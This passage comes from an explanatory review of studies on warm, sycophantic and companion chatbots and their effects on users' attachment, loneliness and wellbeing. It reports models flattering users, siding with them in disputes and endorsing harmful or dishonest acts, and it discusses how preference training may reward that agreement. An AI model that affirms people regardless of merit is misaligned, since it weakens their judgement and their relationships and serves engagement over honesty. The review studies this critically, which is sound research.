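Politeness explains some of the goodbyes, since many people thank chatbots too. Among people who had only a single session, 28% said goodbye. The rate was 16 percentage points higher among those who took part for a month, which may reflect the time they spent getting to know the chatbot, although people who stick with a month-long study may also be more inclined to finish things properly. People who said goodbye scored much higher on separation distress than those who didn't (66 against 36), which suggests that the choice to say goodbye and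 the questionnaire partly measure the same thing.

The goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth. Like attachment, they were most common at the moderate dose, but they were also frequent at the coldest setting, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Kirk and colleagues suspect that some people were curious to see how such a formal system would respond to a farewell. The response may have disappointed some of them, since 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Saying goodbye also doesn't show dependence, because people say goodbye even to colleagues they will never think of again.

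### No gain in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Warm versions had no detectable effect on either score. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13), which makes even a small benefit or harm of 0.2 unlikely. The ChatGPT trial also found no detectable effects, but it had too few people in each group to exclude effects of that size. Both trials compared chatbots with each other rather than with no chatbot.

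Discussing emotional topics may have led to slightly worse emotional health than debating policy, with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations at the end of the month. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, while the political group was 0.16 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something that could have benefited people. It is surprising, though, that debating topics such as the National Health Service with a chatbot would improve emotional health. The comparison with the one-session group was not randomised, and the people who joined the longer study may have differed in ways that their starting scores do not capture. Daily attention to their own problems might also lead people to rate their wellbeing lower without feeling any different.

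### The "dependency" profile

In an exploratory analysis, Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking and wanting had moved apart, by estimating two trends for each participant. Liking was the trend in daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting was the trend in weekly separation distress. The directions of the two trends gave four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
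|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the 23.4% whose wanting rose while their liking fell a dependency profile. If Ruth had been in the trial, and her ratings of the chatbot had fallen from 70 to 68 over the month while her sadness on Fridays rose from 30 to 33, she would probably have belonged to this group. She could have belonged to it without feeling that she needed the chatbot and without any harm to the rest of her life.

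The profile is also less common than chance would make it. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both would be

0.682 × 0.425 ≈ 29%

The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to rise and fall together, as they do for most pleasures. The useful question is whether a warm chatbot makes the profile more common.

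Kirk and colleagues express the answer as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. An earlier version of the paper reports an odds ratio of 1.32 between warm and cold versions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The overall figure of 23.4% implies a base rate of roughly 21% among people with the cold versions, which gives:

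- odds with a cold version: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.266
- odds with a warm version: 0.266 × 1.32 ≈ 0.351
- risk with a warm version: 0.351 ÷ 1.351 ≈ 0.26
- number needed to harm: 1 ÷ (0.26 − 0.21) = 20

The revised paper puts the number at 23, based on a difference of 4.3 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 1.28. In a group of 100 people, a warm chatbot would move about four more into the profile. When warm chatbots discussing emotional topics were compared with cold ones discussing politics, the revised number was 11, or about nine more people in every 100. The earlier version of the paper gave 12, based on an odds ratio of 1.63 and a base rate of about 18%.

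These numbers are imprecise. About 800 people had a warm version and 800 a cold one, so the 95% confidence interval for the 4.3-point difference runs from about 0.2 to 8.5 points. The number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or close to 500. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase in the profile. When the result is in the expected direction, a one-sided test gives half the p-value of the usual two-sided test. The earlier version's result for warmth (p = 0.012) would still meet the usual 5% standard if its p-value were doubled, but its separate result for emotional topics (p = 0.037) would not.

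### Is separation distress wanting?

The larger problem is what the weekly question measured. In the first three weeks, a participant who was sad that the conversations were "finished this week" faced a weekend without the chatbot. In the fourth week they faced losing it for good. Most of the rise in separation distress came in that last week. If sadness had stayed completely flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points, a straight line through the four scores would still climb by

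(1.5 × 6.4) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.9 points a week

Kirk and colleagues report this as the average trend. A person could therefore enter the dependency profile by tiring slightly of the chatbot and being a little sorry when the study ended. A later analysis measured how far the trends diverged as well as their direction, and found a clearer gap with warm versions and emotional topics. This answers the objection that tiny changes decided the profiles, but the jump in the last week affects the later analysis too.

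Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. In attachment theory, it is one of four ordinary signs of a bond, along with staying close to someone, turning to them for comfort and drawing security from them, according to Harvard D3's account of research on AI companions. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting is a pull towards a reward, often set off by a reminder of it. They argue that distress at going without the reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. Wadsley and Ihssen asked about something closer to this pull, with statements such as "When I see my phone, I experience a strong desire to check social media".

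The trial did include a similar question, about wishing to talk to the AI between sessions. Kirk and colleagues combined it with a measure of acting on the chatbot's advice to form the reliance score. A warm manner raised that score by only 2.7 points. Their other measure of wanting, the intention to seek AI companionship in future, avoids the problem with the last week's wording and allows a randomised comparison of warm and cold versions. This intention rose more with warm versions, and a single session had no such effect a month later. But people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the trial, so they may have wanted more of that company because they still liked it more, with no gap between liking and wanting.

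Participants who began with worse social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, yet were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. They may have wanted a companion chatbot without liking it much, or they may have had fewer alternatives. Heavy AI users also had more separation distress, by 11 points. Some people seem to bond more readily with any chatbot, even a cold one, but none of 104 tests found that any group reacted more strongly to the specific combination of warmth and emotional topics.

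### Addiction or displacement

Gausen (2025) presented the findings as addiction-like in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the AI Security Institute, which helped run the trial. In this account, people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The trial supports a weaker claim, because participants said they would be more likely to seek companionship but nobody observed them doing so. The schedule also fixed how often they talked, so the trial could not record whether they returned more often than they meant to, the most familiar sign of addiction.

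Kirk and colleagues are more careful in their own discussion. In severe dependence, people continue a habit even though it is damaging their health or livelihood, and the trial found no such damage. They think displacement may fit better, meaning that the conversations are harmless in themselves but take time away from sleep, exercise or company. For example, an hour with a chatbot might leave Ruth no better or worse off, but she could have spent it talking to her sister on the phone.

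This is a reasonable reading of the null results for health, but the trial did not test it. Twenty ten-minute conversations add up to less than three and a half hours in a month, too little to displace much else. The effect of displacement would also depend on what people gave up. Losing ten minutes of scrolling through social media matters less than losing ten minutes of dinner with a friend, and Kirk and colleagues did not report which activities their participants had cut back on.

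## Three weeks of advice from a chatbot that agrees

Kirk and colleagues could not separate warmth from agreement in their trial, because making the chatbot friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Two other sets of experiments varied agreement directly. In the first, a single agreeable exchange left people more convinced that they were in the right and more inclined to use the chatbot again. The second included a three-week trial. People in it came to see an agreeable chatbot as a source of personal advice almost equal to friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

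Research on sycophancy has mostly dealt with explicit claims, as when a chatbot agrees with a user who thinks that Nice is the capital of France. **Social sycophancy** is affirmation of the person, including their actions, their view of a situation and their self-image. It can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user. If Ruth writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her claim but still affirms her actions.

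The Decoder describes a typical case in which someone asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park for not providing bins and told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

### One conversation about a quarrel

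Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They used general requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the verdict had gone against the person posting. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate for each model:

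endorsement rate = replies affirming the action ÷ (replies affirming it + replies rejecting it)

On average, the models sided with the person in 51% of the Reddit cases and affirmed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. The headline finding is that models affirm users' actions 50% more than humans do. That figure only makes sense as a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

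The formula also leaves out replies that took no clear side. This left the typical model with only 885 of its 3,027 replies to the general advice questions, so the rate measures how often models approve when they take a clear side. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in various ways.

They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with GPT-4o, instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. An expanded version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added 801 people who read replies labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. The table shows the effect of agreement compared with disagreement,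 in points on 1-to-7 scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of returning for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, making things better and changing something about oneself. The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the dispute. After a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

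A chatbot's agreement changed people's judgement of their own conflicts about half as much as their judgement of imagined ones, perhaps because they knew far more about their own. The live chats about real conflicts are the more realistic test, but they are weaker evidence of harm because no outsider had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If Ruth complained after her sister cancelled a visit for the third time, a chatbot that persuaded Ruth to apologise would not clearly have helped her.

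The word "dependence" in the paper's title is also stronger than the evidence for it. That evidence is higher trust and the ratings in the last column of the table, where people said how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions after reading one reply or having one conversation. People satisfied with any service would answer the same way. The ratings show an intention to rely on the chatbot, but there is no evidence that anyone needed it, missed it or came back to it.

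The first experiment helps with the question Kirk and colleagues left open, because it varied tone separately from agreement. Some participants read replies written in the style of a close friend, and others read neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, their willingness to repair the conflict or, in the *Science* version, their intention to return. For a single reply, then, agreement seems to matter more than friendliness. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not make them less susceptible to it.

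None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot. The agreeable version in the live chats endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the critical version was the unusual one. Part of the 1.03-point difference may therefore have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

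### How newer models score

Social sycophancy was still common in models from 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four of them on similar Reddit disputes. They compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use. These are the shares of responses that counted as sycophantic, pooled over four measures:

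| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These figures cover different behaviour from the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, so they do not show that sycophancy has risen since. Three of the measures count replies that validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's account of events, all of which can be ordinary tact. The fourth measure, which is harder to excuse, counts how often a model sides with both people in a conflict. Klem and Peters gave each model the two sides in separate conversations, such as a 15-year-old angry that their mother went out without making dinner, and the mother who wanted an evening with her colleagues. A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek did so in 82.3%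 of cases through the API and 43% in the app, while ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app than through the API.

For three of the four models, tests through the API would have understated the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Three weeks of agreement

Between January and April 2026, researchers ran five studies with 3,075 American adults, all using GPT-4o, and included the neutral chatbot that the earlier experiments lacked. To make it, they had the model write a reply without instructions to take sides, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups:

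- a sycophantic chatbot;
- the neutral chatbot;
- a challenging chatbot, which pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning;
- no chatbot.

People in the first three groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each involving something possibly unwise that the user was considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. About 84% completed every session.

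By the end, people using the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The chatbot had narrowed the gap between the two, with a standardised effect of 0.19. The ChatGPT trial had already suggested that a month of personal conversation shifts people's preferences towards AI. In this trial, people in all three chatbot groups discussed personal problems, so the 0.19 reflects the added effect of the chatbot's agreement.

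This effect is small. With around 340 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 or more. Weekly measurements make the trial more sensitive than that, but an estimate so close to the limit could easily be too high or too low. The result is more credible because this was one of four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance.

Satisfaction with social life was not one of the four. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the comparison group. That difference is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. Because this was one of many exploratory outcomes in the surveys, the chance of a false alarm is higher, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

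People apparently spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it slightly less. Kirk and colleagues had suggested displacement to explain their own results, but if the chatbot in this study had been replacing friends, people should have spent less time with them. However, all these outcomes are self-reported, and someone estimating their social time may not notice that they have stopped confiding in a friend they still see every week.

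The group without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, and the weekly question about advice concerned each person's assigned chatbot, which this group did not have. Its members can be compared with chatbot users on the other three primary outcomes, which were feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. The shift in where people would seek advice is only a difference between chatbots, so we cannot tell from it whether three weeks with a neutral chatbot would have left people any keener on AI than three weeks without one.

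The effect of agreement was probably larger than it would be in everyday use, because the topics gave the sycophantic chatbot plenty of bad ideas to endorse and the neutral chatbot was less affirming than most commercial products. But some people will use these products for years, and nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing after three weeks or level off. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were in no better or worse a mood than people who used the other two. Similarly, warm and cold versions made no difference to emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

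The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. The researchers conclude that sycophancy affects the median user. They point out, correctly, that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of people, but a tiny loss of satisfaction spread over a population is a different problem from severe harm to a few. Tests for differences between subgroups are much less sensitive than tests of the overall effect, so the trial could have missed an unusually vulnerable group.

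### Why friends might seem harder work

The researchers propose that an agreeable chatbot changes what people expect from one another. Feeling understood by another person normally takes effort. Ruth has to find a good moment to ring her sister, explain what happened and put up with questions about her own part in it. The chatbot makes her feel understood within seconds. Once she is used to that, a conversation with her sister that would have satisfied her a month ago may seem slow and slightly disappointing.

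Three of the smaller studies support parts of this account. In the first, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support from someone close or from a chatbot would matter to them. They associated emotional and self-esteem support with people. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one provided more of both. In the third, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them.

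The third study also included a mediation analysis, which asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researchers considered four possible steps, all of them ratings of the chatbot conversation: how helpful and easy it was, how certain people felt afterwards and how well understood they felt. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = (effect of the chatbot on feeling understood) × (change in expected effort for each point of feeling understood)

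Suppose the sycophantic chatbot raised the feeling of being understood by 0.8 points, and each extra point went with 0.25 points more expected effort. The indirect effect on expected effort would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 points.

Random assignment supports the first number but not the second, because feeling understood was not randomly assigned. Someone whose sister is a poor listener may be especially grateful for the chatbot's attention and also expect a difficult phone call with her. The two ratings would then rise together even if neither affected the other. People also gave both ratings within minutes of each other, after the conversation, so the timing can't show whether one influenced the other. The analysis was exploratory, and participants were only predicting how a conversation would go.

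The lower satisfaction may also have a simpler explanation. The sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others. People who followed it may have treated their friends worse and had less pleasant evenings, without any change in their standards. A follow-up found that sycophancy did not make people blame the other person more, so it is less likely that blame led them to behave worse, though they could still have acted on bad advice. This finding also limits what one can conclude from the earlier experiments, since people can feel more in the right without thinking worse of the other side.

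A more direct test would have all participants spend time with the same stranger after three weeks with different chatbots. If those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated the stranger as less understanding than the others did, but the stranger noticed no difference in how the groups behaved, a change in standards would be the better explanation.

If people do come to avoid difficult conversations, they may also get worse at them. Myra Cheng, who led the earlier experiments, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). A three-week trial is unlikely to detect such a loss.

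### From approval to training

In the last of the five studies, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

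Cheng and colleagues argue that such preferences can make chatbots more sycophantic. Developers commonly collect pairs of replies to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people choose, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. In the usual formula, the scores predict each choice:

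chance that reply A beats reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The 500 choices show how this could favour agreement. Suppose the remaining 45.4% had split evenly between the neutral and challenging chatbots, at 22.7% each, and people's tastes stayed the same with only two options. People would then choose the sycophantic reply over the neutral one 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 22.7) ≈ 71% of the time, which corresponds to a score 0.88 higher. Unless the reward model can predict from the question who would rather hear criticism, training pushes the chatbot towards agreeing with everyone, including the 29% who would have chosen the neutral reply.

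The more agreeable chatbot then gets more approval and more return visits, so a company that measures success by either has no obvious reason to correct it. The argument is weaker because these people chose after three turns with each chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of warm chatbots faded over a month, and the appeal of agreement might fade too.

The link between preference training and sycophancy is also uncertain. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Such models first learn to predict text, then imitate example conversations, and then train on preferences. On a test of social sycophancy, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after the first stage, 74.5% after the second and 73.7% after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training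 raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy in these models came from the earlier stages.

This is good evidence that preference training need not be the main direct cause, but it does not show that such training is harmless. In the preference data for all three models, the replies marked as better scored higher for sycophancy than those marked as worse, on a measure taken from inside the models. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. A small model could therefore learn a tendency to agree from those conversations. All three models are also far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, whose makers do not publish their training data.

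Whichever stage of training makes a chatbot sycophantic, the company has a commercial incentive not to fix it, because many users like the sycophancy. In the live-chat experiment, people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the agreeable model than to the critical one.

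## A year with companion chatbots: two long-term surveys

In the trials described so far, which lasted three or four weeks, researchers decided how often people talked to a chatbot. Two surveys published in 2026 followed people for about a year while they used chatbots as much as they liked. One covered users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Heavier users spent less time with other people and had slightly lower wellbeing. The other survey covered adults in four countries and found that emotional isolation predicted an increase in social chatbot use, and vice versa. A year is long enough for habits to settle, but because neither survey randomly assigned chatbot use, it is much harder to tell how those habits affect people.

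### Who kept using Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about twelve months later, between August 2025 and May 2026. All participants had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the study excluded people who tried it once and left. The researchers had no access to Character.AI's updates and cannot tie the results to a particular model.

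The surveys measured use in three ways. Interaction intensity combined daily time, the number of chatbot characters a person felt able to confide in, and agreement with statements such as "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine". It also included whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots, so a high score partly reflects attachment. Companionship use was how much people turned to the chatbots for company, and self-disclosure was how easy they found it to be open with a character.

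The table shows how each measure at the start predicted all three a year later, with the other measures held constant. The figures are in standard deviations.

| At the start | Later intensity | Later companionship use | Later self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Companionship as main purpose | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.14 |

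A person whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start tended to be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Heavy early use also predicted more companionship and more disclosure later. For example, someone who spends an hour each evening on a detective story with a chatbot may, after a year, be telling the detective character about her divorce. The finding fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that people can find emotional support by accident while using a chatbot for something else.

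The evidence that companionship leads to heavier use is weaker. The figure of 0.40 fell to 0.03 and was no longer significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots instead of from a question about their main purpose.

A quarter of those who returned for the follow-up (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds of still using them, which would raise an average person's chance from about 75% to 86%. Companionship use and self-disclosure made no detectable difference. If companionship usually led to strong dependence, people who used the chatbots for company should have been the most likely to continue. However, these figures don't show how hard anyone found it to stop.

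### Less time with people

In both surveys, participants rated six statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered their satisfaction with life, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, sense of belonging and support from others. In the follow-up, participants also estimated how much time they had spent with people in person on an average day in the past week.

Zhang and colleagues used these answers to test for displacement. People with higher intensity at the follow-up spent less time with others (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). As in the mediation analysis of the sycophantic chatbot, the indirect effect is the product of the two:

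−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Using Character.AI one standard deviation more intensively is estimated to be associated with wellbeing 0.02 standard deviations lower through time spent with people in person. The published spread of answers implies that the wellbeing score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. That is roughly the change if one person in five marked one of the six statements a single step lower. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.001), which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it. Companionship use and self-disclosure had indirect effects of the same size.

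Lower in-person interaction seems to explain less than a third of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, judging by Zhang and colleagues' coefficients, though they conclude that it is the main explanation. The total association between intensity of use and wellbeing is about −0.08, with −0.02 through time in person and −0.06 direct. The direct association was not significant in the full group (p = 0.074), but that isn't evidence of no effect. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, it was larger (−0.11) and significant.

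The study also did not observe displacement, because the researchers asked about time with people only once. Someone who sees few people now may have seen just as few before using Character.AI. There is experimental evidence for general-purpose assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a randomly assigned two-week break from these assistants increased in-person contact.

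### What two surveys cannot settle

Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later. Higher use was linked to lower wellbeing when both were measured in the follow-up survey. Heavy use at the start predicted heavy use a year later, but the study cannot establish whether heavy use came before lower wellbeing.

As in the ChatGPT trial, adjusting for starting scores cannot account for events between the first survey and the follow-up. A man whose marriage ends ten months after the first survey might see fewer people, feel worse and start spending his evenings on Character.AI. His follow-up answers would look the same as those of someone harmed by the chatbot.

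The surveys did not measure how much people used chatbots in the months between them, so Zhang and colleagues simulated it. They averaged each person's two measurements, with varying weights, and added random noise. The link between use and wellbeing was negative at every weighting, but it weakened as the first measurement was given more weight. The simulation treats use as moving between the two measured levels, so it cannot show a sudden change in, say, month ten. A better test would be to add a third survey in the middle of the period and check whether use at that point predicted wellbeing at the end.

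The other problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Most had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, and about nine in ten of those still active there completed the follow-up. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. If many happy heavy users dropped out, the results would make heavy use look worse than it is.

The researchers used each person's first answers to estimate how likely that person was to return to the survey, then adjusted the results accordingly. This standard correction cannot fully account for things they did not measure, such as a new relationship or a spell of depression during the year.

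The dropout also makes a simple comparison of averages misleading. Satisfaction with life averaged 4.99 at the start and 4.41 at the follow-up, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only those who came back, who tended to be less happy to begin with.

### Loneliness and use in four countries

More frequent surveys make it easier to tell whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times in a year. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Participants did not have to use chatbots, and in each survey 26% to 30% had used one socially in the previous four months.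 Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

In simplified form, a study like this estimates two equations from each survey to the next:

later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier isolation

The terms a and c account for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and of chatbot users to keep using chatbots. If d is positive, isolation predicts more chatbot use than a person's earlier use would suggest. If b is positive, chatbot use predicts more isolation than a person's earlier isolation would suggest. A cycle requires both b and d to be positive.

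When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people felt, they found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted a later increase in the other. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by suggesting that a few months of chatbot use might make someone feel more isolated without changing their whole view of their place among other people, which is more stable. This is plausible, since chatbot use can't predict much change in a measure that barely changes. But passing moods and chance also affect answers to a single question more than scores on a longer scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses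 as exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

Suppose Ruth feels lonely in January and starts talking to a chatbot after dinner, when she used to ring her sister. The chats are pleasant, so she barely notices the loss. By May her sister has got used to not hearing from her and also rings less often. Ruth is now lonelier and talks to the chatbot more. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but should not replace better food.

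Even if both halves of the cycle are real, it need not escalate. If b and d are both 0.1, an extra point of isolation in January would add 0.1 points of chatbot use by May, which would add 0.01 points of isolation by September. Each cycle would add less than the one before. For loneliness to keep growing, the effects would have to be much stronger, or something else would have to keep adding to it, such as friends giving up on someone after enough unanswered messages.

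Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, but researchers can still confuse the two. For example, a friendship that fades over a year could cause someone to start using a chatbot in spring and to feel isolated by summer.

Folk and Dunn checked whether some sudden changes in participants' lives could explain the results. Hedrih reports that major life events such as moving house or a breakup did not predict more chatbot use, so they are an unlikely explanation. Slower changes are harder to rule out. The data are also incomplete, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

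### Who fares worse

In an earlier study of Character.AI, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at differences between users. They surveyed 1,131 people, 237 of whom also donated their conversations. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

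People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale than others who used them as intensively. Overall, wellbeing was 0.27 points higher for each additional standard deviation of use intensity, the opposite of the follow-up result. The follow-up compared people who had started with similar wellbeing, and many of the happiest and heaviest users had dropped out of it. The intensity scale also includes an item about being proud to say one uses chatbots, which cheerful people may find easier to agree with.

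Zhang and colleagues report that companionship was more strongly linked to low wellbeing among intensive users. The regression coefficients show where this comes from. For people with other purposes, each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points more wellbeing. For companionship users, the figure was 0.31 lower:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users who talked more were therefore no worse off than those who talked less. The gap widened because heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing among other users.

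By contrast, willingness to self-disclose went with lower wellbeing among companionship users, by about 0.30 points per standard deviation. Among other users, it went with wellbeing about 0.08 points higher, which is closer to the usual finding that people who confide in others have better wellbeing. But only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose, and the pattern was not significant when the researchers instead identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots.

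The donated conversations suggest one reason disclosure and low wellbeing go together. Among high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". People in that much pain would have low wellbeing whether or not they told a chatbot about it. A chatbot might still make things worse by responding badly or by taking the place of someone who could help.

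People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, disclosed more to them and had much lower wellbeing. But the link between companionship use and wellbeing was about the same for them as for people with many close ties. Chatbot companionship did not appear to make up for a small network or do extra damage to people with one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intensive use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks, but the paper's coefficients show the opposite. Each additional standard deviation of intensity went with about 0.36 points more wellbeing for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points more for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger than average.

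Surveys of other groups found different patterns. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was greater among people with few human ties. Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, for *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely only if they also had strong support from people. Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

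The two studies therefore conflict on whether people with little human support benefit most or not at all. Age might explain the difference, because a widow who can no longer get out may have few conversations for a chatbot to replace, whereas a student who avoids classmates misses practice at making friends. The researchers also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users at a single point in time, while Hu measured how supported students felt.

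Chen and colleagues also asked the 168 companionship users about feeling distressed when the system was unavailable and having trouble limiting their conversations. Those who scored higher on this measure of emotional dependence were lonelier than others who used AI equally often and had similar ties to other people. Whether someone like Ruth can manage without the chatbot may therefore be a better sign of how she is doing than how often she talks to it, though loneliness could be causing the dependence.

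## Two weeks without an AI assistant

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. This tested whether general-purpose assistants reduce people's time with others. The surveys of companion users could not show whether chatbots had that effect, because people with less company might have turned to chatbots. Most participants in the study had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, but those who stopped for two weeks still became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person.

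### Why take a chatbot away

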